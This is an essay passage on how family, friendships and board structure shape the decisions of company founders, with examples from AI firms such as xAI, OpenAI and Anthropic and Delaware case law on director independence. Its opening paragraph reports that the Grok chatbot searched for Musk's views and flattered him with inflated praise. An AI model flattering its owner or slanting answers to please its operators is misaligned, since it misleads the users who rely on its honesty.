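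The founder of an AI company can also change an adviser's answers if the adviser is the company's chatbot. In July 2025 users noticed that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions, and xAI changed Grok's instructions. That November, Grok told users that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and ranked Musk among the greatest minds in history. Musk blamed manipulative prompts for these answers, and many of the answers soon disappeared. He probably did not rely on Grok for an honest opinion of himself, but another founder might ask a company chatbot about a risky decision without knowing that employees had trained it to please the boss.

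## Family and outside commitments: their measured effects on executives

A family could change how a founder behaves even if no relative ever mentioned the company. Parents may care more about the distant future because their children will live in it, and may feel more sympathy for people outside the company, such as the teenagers who use its products. Most people want their family to think well of them, so a founder may avoid decisions that would be embarrassing to explain at home. A founder who is also a parent, a spouse or a churchgoer keeps those roles after losing the job, which should make it easier to admit a mistake or step down.

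Researchers have rarely tested these ideas directly. Gregory Thomas and colleagues came close to testing the one about time horizons in *The Impact of Parenthood on Environmental Attitudes and Behaviour* (2018), which followed people in a large British survey before and after they had children. New parents did not generally become greener. Only those who already cared a lot about the environment wanted to do slightly more after having a child.

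*Entrepreneurial and Parental Love* (2017), by Marja-Liisa Halko and colleagues, used brain scans to compare 21 fathers looking at pictures of their children with 21 founders looking at pictures of their companies, and reported similar patterns of activity. The similarity may help explain why founders find it so hard to leave their companies, but it doesn't show that having children makes leaving easier.

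Most of the other evidence links executives' private lives to figures that companies report, such as pay, investment and profit. Hardly any of it is about founders in particular.

### Why researchers study daughters

If married executives behave differently from single ones, marriage may not be the reason:

observed difference = effect of marriage + difference that would have existed anyway

Married and unmarried executives could have been very different before marriage, because cautious people may be more likely to marry. Having a child is also usually a choice, and a couple may wait until the company is doing well. But hardly anyone chooses the child's sex. Fathers of daughters and fathers of sons should therefore be alike on average before the birth, so a later difference between them is probably due to the child's sex.

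Family size complicates comparisons between executives with and without daughters. The chance that a parent of n children has at least one daughter is about 1 − (1/2)^n, which is 50% with one child and 87.5% with three. Executives with a daughter therefore tend to have more children than those without, and researchers have to adjust for this or consider only the sex of the first child.

In *Shaped by Their Daughters*, Cronqvist and Yu (2017) studied chief executives of large American companies in the S&P 500 index from 1992 to 2012. They used public sources to identify the 1,084 children of 416 chief executives, and compared companies' ratings for corporate social responsibility, which covers matters such as diversity, the environment and employee relations. Companies whose chief executive had a daughter scored about 9.1% higher than the median company. The effect was about a quarter as large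 as the effect of having a female chief executive.

The result held when Cronqvist and Yu looked at first-born children and when they compared successive chief executives of the same company. But the executives averaged 2.6 children, so probably only about a fifth had no daughter, and the comparison may depend on fewer than 100 people. The estimate has also changed from the 11.9% that Money reported from an earlier version of the study, which covered 379 companies.

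A better rating does not necessarily mean less harm. Aaron Chatterji, David Levine and Michael Toffel tested the same agency's environmental ratings in *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?* (2009). Bad marks predicted slightly more pollution and more violations in later years, but good marks did not predict cleaner behaviour. A founder with a daughter might improve the company's diversity policies without making its products safer.

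Studies disagree about whether having daughters affects how other powerful people act. Ebonya Washington found in 2008 that members of the US Congress with daughters voted more liberally, especially on reproductive rights. Mia Costa and colleagues covered more Congresses in *Family Ties?* (2019) and found little support for this. Paul Gompers and Sophie Wang studied venture capital, which is closer to the technology industry. They reported in *And the Children Shall Lead* (2017) that firms were more likely to hire women as investors when their partners had more daughters.

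None of this shows how becoming a parent affects an executive. Fewer than 5% of the chief executives had no children, and Cronqvist left them out, according to the NZ Herald. The chief executives' average age was 57, so many of the daughters, unlike a founder's newborn, were adults who may have influenced their fathers by talking about their own careers.

### Danish fathers and their employees' pay

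In *Fatherhood and Managerial Style*, Dahl, Dezsö and Ross (2012) studied executives before and after the birth of a child, using government records from 1996 to 2006 on 10,655 private Danish companies with at least ten employees. Of the 18,773 men who ran these companies, 1,383 had a child during that time. The researchers compared what the same employee earned under the same boss before and after the birth, adjusting for changes such as promotions and the company's profits.

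After a male boss had a child, his employees each earned about 0.2% less than they otherwise would have, or roughly $100 a year, while his own pay rose by 4.9%. At a company of average size (86 employees), the lower wages would have saved about 48,000 kroner a year, and the boss's raise would have cost about 34,000. It looks as if fathers took more for their own families at their employees' expense.

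But the effect on employees depended on which child it was:

| Child born to the chief executive | Change in women's pay | Change in men's pay |
|---|---|---|
| First child, a daughter | +1.1% | +0.6% |
| First child, a son | +0.8% | −0.5% |
| Later daughter | −0.1% (may be chance) | −0.2% |
| Later son | −0.4% | −0.5% |

Dahl and colleagues suggest that every child makes a man want more for his family, that a first daughter also makes him more generous to everyone, and that a first child of either sex makes him think better of women. This explanation fits the table, but they did not state formal hypotheses to test, and dividing 1,592 births by sex and birth order leaves much smaller groups. After a first daughter, the boss's pay rose along with his employees' pay, so he cannot simply have been moving money from them to himself.

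The study is strongest on the difference between daughters and sons. Dahl and colleagues say they cannot prove that having a child caused the fall in wages, because these men mostly chose when to have children. They also observed what the men paid, but not their values. Still, the results show how Cronqvist and Yu could be right about daughters even if fatherhood usually makes executives less generous, because a daughter may offset only part of that effect.

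### Marriage and risk

Roussanov and Savor (2014), in *Marriage and Managers' Attitudes to Risk*, looked up the marital status of chief executives of American listed companies between 1993 and 2008 and classified about a fifth as single. Share prices were 24% more volatile at companies with single chief executives, but these companies were smaller and younger, and adjusting for such differences reduced the gap to about 3%. For example, a company with annual share-price volatility of 37% under a married chief executive would have about 38.2% under a single one.

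Single chief executives also invested about 10% more than married ones, counting research, advertising and acquisitions. Married chief executives cut investment when risks specific to their company rose, but single ones did not. Roussanov and Savor favor the explanation that single people take more risks because getting richer than their peers would help them find a more desirable partner. They accept that marriage could instead change people's preferences directly.

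The data on marriages were incomplete. Roussanov and Savor assumed that a chief executive was single unless they found evidence of a marriage, so they may have wrongly counted obscure executives of young, risky companies as single. The result did not change when they adjusted for how often the news media mentioned each executive.

Roussanov and Savor used differences in state divorce law to separate the effect of marriage from the kind of person who marries. Some states divide property acquired during a marriage equally, which makes divorce expensive for the richer spouse, while others let a judge decide. Chief executives in equal-division states were less likely to be married, and the results held when Roussanov and Savor used only the differences in marital status that the law could explain.

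This method works only if divorce law affects a company's risks solely through marriage. California and Washington both have equal division and many technology companies. Roussanov and Savor compared companies within the same industry, which helps, but a software company in Silicon Valley may take more risks than one in Ohio for reasons unrelated to its chief executive's marriage.

Volatility measures risk to shareholders. A cautious chief executive may avoid a large acquisition and still release a product that harms its users.

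### Bereavement and illness

If spouses and children steady an executive, the executive's company might do worse after one of them dies. In *Do CEOs Matter?* (2010), Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon matched Danish companies' accounts with the national population register and identified deaths among chief executives' relatives between 1994 and 2002, including those of 733 spouses and 282 children. In the year of a relative's death and the two years after it, operating profit fell by about 0.7% of the company's assets. When the chief executive died, it fell by 1.7% of assets.

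Profits fell most after the death of a child, followed by that of a spouse. The death of a mother-in-law had no significant effect. Some of the relatives may have worked for the company, but profits fell by a similar amount when the relative was under 16 or over 75 and so unlikely to have worked there. Bereavements among other board members had no clear effect on profits.

These results show that executives' private lives affect their companies, but they are weak evidence that families improve executives' judgement. Profitability fell but returned to normal after about three years. Grief and time away from work explain this better than the loss of a trusted adviser, because the adviser's advice would still be missing after that.

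The same three economists, Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020), later studied illness, which takes executives away from work without the loss of a relative. *Do CEOs Matter?* used hospital records for the chief executives of 12,753 Danish companies between 1996 and 2012. A ten-day stay reduced operating profitability by 0.5 percentage points, or 5.8% of its average level. Stays by other senior managers had about half the effect. People usually miss many more days of work than they spend in hospital. Danish employees who spent four to six days in hospital were absent for 39 days that year, compared with seven for those who were never admitted.

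The economists checked whether failing companies were making their bosses ill by looking separately at illnesses that doctors do not link to stress, and found similar results. A founder who takes a month off with a new baby is healthier and can still answer the phone, so the absence probably harms the company less. Shareholders may well still lose something when a founder spends more time at home, but people outside the company may not mind if it moves a little more slowly.

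### Golf, religion and other boards

Leisure could also give a founder some distance from the company, but Biggerstaff, Cicero and Puckett (2014), in *Shirking CEOs*, treat it as a failure to do the job. They studied golf because many American players record their rounds to calculate a handicap. According to HeraldNet's *Ahem*, the sample was more than 350 chief executives of large and medium-sized American companies between 2008 and 2012.

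The quarter of executives who golfed most played at least 22 rounds a year. Their companies' return on assets was more than one percentage point lower than the others', and the companies' market value relative to assets was almost 10% lower. A bored executive at a struggling company might play more golf, so Biggerstaff and colleagues also looked only at the variation in golf explained by local weather, and the link with poor performance remained.

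Still, the effect looks too large to come from the lost hours alone. At four or five hours a round, 22 rounds take about 100 hours, or roughly two working weeks. Ten days in hospital, which usually lead to a much longer absence, reduced profitability at Danish companies by only half a percentage point. The countries and measures differ, but the gap suggests that executives who play that often may be less interested in the company in general. The study also can't show whether golf gives executives perspective, and those who play with other chief executives meet few people from outside business that way.

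Founders are less likely to have this problem, because the executives with the most money invested in their companies played least. Founders are more likely to work too much, which the study does not cover.

Religion gives some founders an authority above the company and friends outside it, but researchers have mostly measured how religious the area around a company is, rather than the founder. Gilles Hilary and Kai Wai Hui found in *Does Religion Matter in Corporate Decision Making in America?* (2009) that companies based in more religious counties took fewer risks and invested less. Sean McGuire, Thomas Omer and Nathan Sharp reported in 2012 that companies in religious areas had fewer accounting irregularities.

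These places differ in many other ways, and a founder may not share the local faith. Executives who seem devout can also commit fraud. Bernard Ebbers taught Sunday school while running the telephone company WorldCom, and in 2005 a court sentenced him to 25 years in prison for an $11 billion accounting fraud.

A seat on another company's board puts a founder among people who are not subordinates and lets the founder watch another chief executive answer questions. *Board Seat Accumulation by Executives* (Tod Perry and Urs Peyer, 2005) examined how investors react to news that an executive is taking such a seat. The share price of the executive's own company tended to fall if the executive owned little of its stock, and the reaction was better if the executive owned more. Investors seem to have worried that the seat would distract the executive. Share prices don't measure whether such seats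 make executives more open to criticism.

### Giving the money away

Philanthropy could weaken a founder's financial reason to take risks with other people's safety. Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares in the company. Dario Amodei set out the pledge in a January 2026 essay in which he warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society" (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). At the price of the November listing, the gifts would be worth $112 billion.

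Anthropic's founders together own roughly a tenth of the company, so if its value rose by $100 billion, they would gain about $10 billion before the gifts and about $2 billion after them. They would keep their majority of the general vote either way, because it comes from the separate Class F share.

The pledge therefore reduces a financial motive but does not change who controls the company. The financial motive remains substantial because each founder would keep shares worth about $4 billion at the listing price.

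The founders can also change their minds. Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that Anthropic's prospectus describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients, and a lock-up prevents them from selling most of their shares for up to a year after the listing. Other rich people have been slow to keep similar promises. In *The Giving Pledge at 15* (2025), the Institute for Policy Studies, a left-wing think tank, examined the Giving Pledge, under which billionaires promise to give away at least half their wealth. The institute found that only one couple among the living Americans who signed in the first year had already given away that much.

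A founder who keeps the promise may still want the share price to rise, because the gift would be worth more. Anthropic has tied other charitable money to its shares. Canelakes writes that the board may add another 2% of the company to its Public Benefit Fund each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. A founder under pressure to release a product early could sincerely believe that the profits would save lives.

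In December 2015 Mark Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, announced the birth of their first daughter and promised to give away 99% of their Facebook shares during their lifetimes. Facebook told investors at the time that he intended to keep his majority of the votes for the foreseeable future. The following year it proposed issuing non-voting shares, which would have let him give away most of his wealth without losing that majority, but it later abandoned the plan.

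Large gifts also give founders influence, because they can choose which causes, researchers and campaigners receive the money, and no outsider can overrule them.

### What founders say about their families

Zuckerberg and Chan made their promise in a public letter to their daughter, quoted by Cronqvist and Yu, which said she had given them "a reason to reflect on the world we hope you live in". The letter is consistent with the view that parenthood widens a person's concern. But a complaint by the Massachusetts attorney general, made public in 2023, alleges that Zuckerberg later overruled colleagues who wanted to ban Instagram filters imitating cosmetic surgery because of the possible harm to girls. He had two daughters by then. He reportedly thought that users wanted the filters and that evidence of harm was lacking. Meta says the complaint quotes its documents selectively.

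Sam Altman told an interviewer at the TED conference in April 2025 that time away from his son now felt like a great sacrifice, but he did not promise that fatherhood would improve his decisions. Those who hoped it would may still be right, since people do not always notice how they have changed.

In a May 2023 CNBC interview, Elon Musk, who has at least 14 children, wondered whether it made sense to sacrifice time with friends and family to build companies if AI could eventually do all the work. He continued to run several companies and founded xAI that year.

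Family can also make a founder want to go faster. Amodei told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in 2025 that his father had died in 2006 of an illness that became largely curable a few years later. He gave this as a reason he understands the benefits of AI and resents being called a "doomer". The experience gave him sympathy for people outside his company, namely patients waiting for a cure. It also gave him an argument against delay, whereas somebody who had lost a relative to a badly tested product might argue for slowing down.

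These founders were all speaking in public, where they had good reason to sound thoughtful. Nobody can know what they would have said and done without their families.

### Which way a family pushes a founder

A founder can care about their own children without caring about other people's. Steve Jobs told the New York Times reporter Nick Bilton in 2010 that his children had not used Apple's new iPad, and that he and his wife limited how much technology their children used at home. A rich founder can similarly protect their own family from many harms without changing the product. If AI destroys jobs, for example, the founder's children will have enough money to live without one.

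A founder cannot buy protection from a disaster that kills everyone, so parents at AI companies share everyone else's interest in preventing one. But a founder who fears for their children may either slow down or race ahead because they trust a rival less than themselves.

The average Danish chief executive in the wage study earned about $126,000 a year, and most of the Americans in the other studies had a board that could dismiss them. Few of these executives had anything like Musk's or Zuckerberg's power, wealth or fame, so the effects may be much larger or smaller for such founders.

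There is some reason to expect larger effects. In the hospital study, the chief executive's absence hurt most at companies with concentrated power, such as family businesses and those without a board. Roussanov and Savor found that the link between being single and taking risks was weaker at companies where large institutions owned more of the shares. Biggerstaff, Cicero and Puckett found in *FORE! An Analysis of CEO Shirking* that boards with more independent directors were more likely to replace chief executives who played a lot of golf, while long-serving chief executives seemed to escape discipline.

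Strong boards and shareholders thus seem to limit how much a chief executive's private life affects the company. Where the founder controls the votes, both the benefits of a happy marriage and the damage from a bitter divorce may be greater.

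## Friends and relatives in the boardroom

A founder's friends can find out much more about the company if they sit on its board. Bill Campbell, the coach who advised Steve Jobs, was also a director of Apple for 17 years, so he could compare what Jobs told him in private with what management told the board. Such a director also has a vote on whether the founder keeps the job. But courts treat a close friendship as a reason to doubt that a director would vote against the founder, because few people want to dismiss a friend.

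### How close is too close

When a founder harms a company, the right to sue belongs to the company, so the board normally decides whether to sue. A shareholder can sue on the company's behalf only by showing reason to doubt that a majority of the directors could decide impartially. Many disputes about directors' friendships arise at this stage, before the shareholder can question anyone under oath.

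The leading Delaware case concerned Martha Stewart, who founded a media and homeware company and controlled 94% of its votes. A shareholder, Monica Beam, alleged that Stewart had endangered the company by illegally selling shares in another business, ImClone, in 2001. Beam had to cast doubt on the impartiality of half the six directors. Stewart and the company's president could not judge the claim impartially, so Beam needed only one more.

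One director, Darla Moore, had been a guest at the same wedding reception as Stewart, and *Fortune* had written about their friendship. Another, Naomi Seligman, had allegedly contacted a publisher at Stewart's request about an unflattering biography. In *Beam v. Stewart*, Veasey (2004) ruled for the Delaware Supreme Court that these ties were not enough to doubt the directors' independence. A shareholder had to show that a director would rather risk their own reputation than the relationship. Veasey accepted that some friendships are as close as family ties, but said most are not.

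This test assumes that directors who protect a friend know they are doing so, but a friend may find the founder's explanation convincing and feel no conflict.

The outcome also depends on which side has the burden of proof. When a board appoints a special committee to decide whether a shareholder's suit should continue, the committee has to prove its own independence. In 2003 a Delaware judge ruled that such a committee at the software company Oracle had not done so. Its two members were Stanford professors, and the executives they were investigating had close ties to Stanford, including as donors. Beam might have done better under that standard, but had to overcome a legal presumption that Stewart's directors were independent.

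Delaware's judges later took friendship more seriously. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that a close friendship of 50 years could undermine a director's independence, as Directors & Boards' *Director independence after Zynga* explains. The following year, in *Sandys v. Pincus*, it considered whether directors of the games company Zynga were independent of Mark Pincus, its founder and controlling shareholder. One director and her husband co-owned a private plane with him. Four of the five justices thought this suggested a relationship that would influence her judgement "like family ties", according to Shearman & Sterling's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Dismissal Of Derivative Suit*. They also doubted the independence of two directors who were partners in a venture capital firm that owned 9.2% of Zynga and had invested in a company founded by Pincus's wife.

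Owning a plane together is stronger evidence of a close friendship than attending the same wedding, because people rarely buy a plane with an acquaintance. Outsiders can also discover shared ownership more easily than years of private dinners. Courts can therefore miss even the closest friendships if the friends own nothing together.

### The friends who set Elon Musk's pay

In January 2018 Tesla's board approved a pay plan worth up to $55.8 billion for Elon Musk, its chief executive. A shareholder, Richard Tornetta, sued. In *Tornetta v. Musk*, McCormick (2024) examined the people who were supposed to bargain with Musk on the shareholders' behalf. Ira Ehrenpreis, who chaired the compensation committee, had known Musk for 15 years and held at least $75 million in his other companies. Antonio Gracias had interests worth over $1 billion in companies Musk controlled, and the two men's families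 took holidays together. Tesla's general counsel, Todd Maron, carried messages between Musk and the committee. He had been Musk's divorce lawyer, and his admiration for Musk moved him to tears while giving evidence.

The directors hardly bargained with Musk over the award. Ehrenpreis testified, "We were not on different sides of things." Musk proposed the size of the award and later reduced it without being asked, which he described as "me negotiating against myself". The directors never asked whether Tesla needed the plan to keep him. He already owned 21.9% of the company, so every $50 billion increase in its value made him more than $10 billion richer, and he had said he did not intend to leave. The directors also did not ask him to promise Tesla a set amount of his time.

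McCormick concluded that Musk had controlled the decision, and she cancelled the plan. Shareholders had approved it, but Tesla had wrongly told them that key directors were independent.

Friendship explains only part of the board's generosity. Linda Johnson Rice, another director, had no compromising ties to Musk, and the board still gave him what he wanted. McCormick drew on research about "superstar" chief executives, whom directors consider so valuable that they hesitate to question them. Directors who didn't know Musk might also have been generous if they believed Tesla would collapse without him.

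Tesla's shareholders approved the plan again in June 2024, after McCormick published her findings, but she refused to restore it. The Delaware Supreme Court restored it in December 2025, by which time the award was worth more than $100 billion, according to Katten's *Delaware Corporate Law at an Inflection Point*. Tornetta received $1 in damages. The justices held that cancelling the plan was the wrong remedy, partly because it would have left Musk unpaid for years of work. Bell, Kristy and Grasso note in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery's Rescission* that the justices left many questions about control and independence unanswered. The court therefore neither endorsed nor overturned McCormick's account of the friendships.

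### Delaware raises the bar

By then Delaware's legislature had made directors' independence harder to challenge by passing a law called SB 21 in March 2025. Many people saw the law as an attempt to keep companies that were thinking of leaving, according to Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026). Musk had already moved Tesla and SpaceX to Texas.

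Under SB 21, courts apply a "heightened" presumption that a listed company's director is independent if the board decides that the director meets the stock exchange's independence rules. A shareholder can overcome this presumption only with "substantial and particularized facts". In the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, nomination by an interested person is not in itself evidence of bias, so a founder can choose a director without weakening the presumption.

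The exchanges don't count employees, executives' close relatives or people who receive large payments from the company as independent directors. They mostly let the board judge whether a friendship compromises a director's independence, so the founder's friends on the board may help decide whether other friends of the founder are independent.

SB 21 also defines a controlling shareholder. Someone without a majority of the votes or the right to elect most of the directors now qualifies only with at least a third of the votes and managerial power. Musk's 21.9% of Tesla would not have met that threshold. The law narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records too, and evidence of a friendship is more likely to be in emails than in board minutes.

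The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the law's main provisions on conflicted transactions in February 2026. That June, in *Ayers v. Foley*, the Court of Chancery applied the new presumption for the first time, in a challenge to a $50 million share award to a company's founder and chairman. *First Court of Chancery Decision Interpreting New DGCL Amendments*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, reports that his directors had served on other boards with him and invested alongside him, including in professional sports teams. The judge found these ties too weak and dismissed the challenge.

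Simmerman, Sorrels and Cramer (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Interprets New Section 144 and Applies Heightened Presumption*, welcome the decision because it reassures directors. They have a point, because experienced people in one industry usually know one another, and a board that excluded them all would be poorly informed. But Delaware now requires shareholders to produce the strongest evidence of friendship at the stage when they are least likely to find it.

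### The case for friendly directors

Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira made the best-known argument for a less strict board in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007). Directors both advise and monitor the chief executive, and much of the information they need for both jobs has to come from the chief executive. A chief executive who tells directors more gets better advice, but also makes it easier for them to interfere.

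A simple version of the trade-off needs three quantities. Let a be the value of better advice to the chief executive, p the probability that an informed board will overrule them, and c the cost to them of being overruled. The chief executive will share information if:

a > pc, or p < a/c

Suppose a chief executive gains 3 from the board's advice and loses 10 if the board overrules them. They will confide in the board only if the chance of being overruled is below 30%. A board that would overrule them half the time will learn nothing from them, and may both advise and monitor less well than a more lenient one. Shareholders who depend on the chief executive for information should therefore choose the strictest board that the chief executive will still confide in. In Adams and Ferreira's full model, the directors also decide how hard to monitor.

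Founders often care more about control than hired managers do. If a founder lost 30 instead of 10 by being overruled, the board would have to keep p below 10% for the founder to confide in it. Mark Zuckerberg, by contrast, has enough votes to replace Meta's directors, so he has little to lose by telling them everything. That lets them advise him very well, though they cannot make him follow the advice.

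Tesla's experience fits this theory poorly. Few large companies have had a friendlier board, yet McCormick found that after the board approved accepting Bitcoin as payment, Musk ended the practice without consulting the directors. He also discussed buying back billions of dollars of shares on an earnings call without their knowledge. Nobody at Tesla could read his company email without his permission unless the law required it. A founder who doesn't much value advice has no reason to share information even with friends, and the experiments on power suggest that such founders may be common.

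The theory also assumes that directors cannot easily learn the facts for themselves. A later model, described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Biased Boards* (2024), predicts that boards will be less friendly when directors can get information more easily. Internal auditors or safety researchers who report directly to the board would therefore weaken the case for appointing the founder's friends.

### What studies of friendly boards have found

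James Westphal found some support for friendly boards in *Collaboration in the Boardroom* (1999), a survey of 243 chief executives and 564 outside directors of American companies. Directors with social ties to the chief executive gave more advice, and the ties did not appear to reduce monitoring. Friendly boards worked best when the chief executive had strong financial incentives to raise the company's value, as most founders do.

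However, Westphal relied largely on what participants said about themselves, and a director may sincerely believe that they are monitoring a friend as closely as they would anyone else. Ehrenpreis and his colleagues could also have pointed to ten meetings over nine months about Musk's pay.

In *It Pays to Have Friends* (2009), Byoung-Hyoun Hwang and Seoyoung Kim studied some of the largest American companies and counted what directors and chief executives had in common, such as a university, military service or home region. By the usual definition, 87% of the boards were independent, but only 62% were when Hwang and Kim also counted social ties.

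The boards that were independent in both senses paid their chief executives less, tied pay more closely to performance, and were more likely to replace a chief executive who performed badly. Attending the same university is a crude measure of friendship, since two people who did so may never have met. But a crude measure would normally make a real effect harder to detect.

Powerful chief executives may get both friendly directors and high pay without one causing the other. Cesare Fracassi and Geoffrey Tate tried to separate cause from effect in *External Networking and Internal Firm Governance* (2012), a study of S&P 1500 companies. They found that powerful chief executives were more likely to get directors they had ties to. They then looked at directors who died or retired, because a death usually changes the number of friends on a board for reasons unrelated to the company's prospects.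 Social ties still appeared to lower the company's value, particularly where shareholders had few other protections. Companies with more of these ties also made more acquisitions that destroyed value.

This evidence is stronger than Westphal's, but both findings may hold for different decisions. In *Costs and Benefits of Friendly Boards during Mergers and Acquisitions* (2015), Breno Schmidt found that investors reacted better to acquisitions by companies with friendly boards when the chief executive was likely to need advice, and worse when the main need was for monitoring. A founder choosing between two technologies may benefit from a friend's opinion, but that friend is a poor choice to investigate the founder.

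Like the research on dual-class shares, these studies measure what happens to shareholders, not to the public.

### Whether control makes people less willing to cooperate

Some founders say that close supervision would make them less committed. Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested a similar idea in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). One participant, the agent, had 120 points and could give some of them to another, the principal, who received two points for each one given. The principal could leave the choice entirely to the agent or first impose a minimum, which differed between groups.

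| Minimum the principal could impose | Average gift without the minimum | Average gift with the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| 10 | 23.0 | 17.5 |
| 20 | 17.4 | 25.4 |

Many agents gave less when the principal imposed a minimum, apparently because they took it as a sign of distrust. With a minimum of 5 or 10, the principal lost more from this reaction than the minimum secured, but with a minimum of 20 the principal gained overall.

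The effect may be smaller than these figures suggest. Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner repeated the two weaker versions with 476 participants in *Hidden Costs of Control* (2012). They again found that control reduced motivation somewhat, but usually not enough to make control backfire.

The experiment also measured generosity between strangers, whereas a founder with a large stake has other reasons to work hard. Musk's stake in Tesla, for example, rewarded him for the company's growth whether or not he felt trusted. People worried about a powerful AI company usually want its founder to refrain from something. If a strict board made the founder slightly less energetic but stopped the release of a dangerous model, the public would be better off.

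Resentment could still do harm if it led the founder to hide things, as Adams and Ferreira would expect. If Falk and Kosfeld's results apply to founders at all, they are a reason to avoid token controls that insult a founder without constraining them. The SEC's system for approving Musk's posts, which he could easily bypass, may be an example.

### Relatives and partners at AI companies

Musk's brother, Kimbal, joined Tesla's board in 2004. Tesla did not count him as independent, and it excluded both brothers' shares from a separate count of the 2018 vote on Elon's pay. Tornetta later dropped his claims against Kimbal, who had argued that he played little or no part in the pay process. The friends on the compensation committee were a greater problem, because Tesla presented them to shareholders as independent, whereas the brothers' closeness was obvious.

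Shivon Zilis's position at OpenAI was less obvious. She joined its nonprofit board in 2020, two years after Musk left it, and was also an executive at his brain-implant company, Neuralink. In November 2021 she had twins with him. The news became public in July 2022, and she remained a director until March 2023, the month Musk incorporated his rival AI company, xAI.

Messages disclosed in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI show that Zilis asked him in February 2018, as he was leaving the board, whether she should stay "close and friendly" with OpenAI to keep information flowing. He said she should. She was an adviser to OpenAI then, not a director, and the exchange does not prove that she later gave him confidential information from the board. She joined the lawsuit as a plaintiff in November 2024. According to the complaint, she had repeatedly raised concerns inside OpenAI about its dealings,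 and the company had ignored them.

Veasey's question in the Stewart case, "independent from whom and independent for what purpose", applies to Zilis. She did not depend on Sam Altman for her career, so she was in some ways well placed to challenge him. But OpenAI's directors could not count on her to be impartial about anything that affected Musk. Her connection to a rival also made her warnings about Altman easier to dismiss, even if they were sound.

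Holden Karnofsky faced a similar conflict on the same board and left earlier. He helped found Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and he joined the board as part of the arrangement. Open Philanthropy disclosed at the time that he was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario and Paul Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI. Christiano, then a researcher, is now a director of OpenAI's foundation. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, after his wife and brother-in-law helped found Anthropic.

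Dario is Anthropic's chief executive, Daniela is its president, and both are directors. Karnofsky joined the company in January 2025 to work on its safety policies. Anthropic had good reason to hire him, since he had been writing about the dangers of AI for years. He has disclosed his marriage to Daniela when writing about the company.

Daniela may be better placed than most relatives to contradict a founder. She co-founded the company, knows the business, and owns about as many shares as Dario. But outsiders cannot tell how often she disagrees with him. The siblings could also reinforce each other's mistakes, and colleagues may hesitate to take sides between them.

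An employee who thinks a safety policy is too weak may have to criticise the work of Karnofsky, who is the president's husband and the chief executive's brother-in-law. Anthropic can reduce this problem by letting employees take such concerns to directors outside the family. In October 2026 neither sibling was on the board's safety and risk committee.

### Separating advice from judgement

American listed companies must disclose family relationships among their directors and executives, and generally must also disclose when they employ a close relative of one of them for more than $120,000 a year. A company could also disclose friendships that involve regular holidays, shared property or large investments. Shareholders would then know about these ties when they elect directors, as Tesla's shareholders did not in 2018.

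Disclosure does not make a friend stricter, though. In *Will Disclosure of Friendship Ties between Directors and CEOs Yield Perverse Effects?* (2014), Jacob Rose and colleagues asked experienced directors to consider cutting research spending in a way that would help a chief executive earn a bonus. Directors were more willing to make the cut if they imagined the chief executive was a friend, and even more willing if the company had disclosed the friendship. They may have felt that disclosure had already dealt with the conflict of interest. Tesla's shareholders also approved Musk's pay again after reading about his friends in a court ruling.

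Recusal works better for a single decision, such as the founder's pay or an investigation into the founder's conduct. The conflicted director stays out of the discussion and the vote, so there must be enough unconflicted directors to make the decision. McCormick considered eight Tesla directors. Four were Musk and the three she found generally beholden to him, and the other four included Ehrenpreis, who led the work on Musk's pay.

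A director whose conflict affects most of a board's business has to leave the board, as Karnofsky did. After Musk founded xAI, Zilis could hardly have avoided the conflict by missing an occasional vote, because OpenAI competes with him in almost everything it does.

Adams and Ferreira suggest a more thorough solution, in which different people do the advising and the supervising. If advisers have no power over the chief executive, the chief executive can safely confide in them, and shareholders can make the supervising board as strict as they like. German law requires large companies to have a supervisory board separate from management, although in practice these boards often give advice too.

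An AI company could let the founder's friends advise without a vote, and leave decisions on pay, investigations, dismissal and the release of dangerous models to directors with no close ties to the founder. Those directors would need their own sources of information, such as a compliance officer who reports to a board committee, as Nvidia's is to do. Otherwise the founder could keep the directors far less informed than the friends.

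The company would also have to decide what an adviser should do after learning something alarming. A founder will not confide in a friend who reports every conversation to the board. The company could adapt the rule for American lawyers, who generally have to keep their clients' secrets but in most states may reveal them to prevent someone's death or serious injury.
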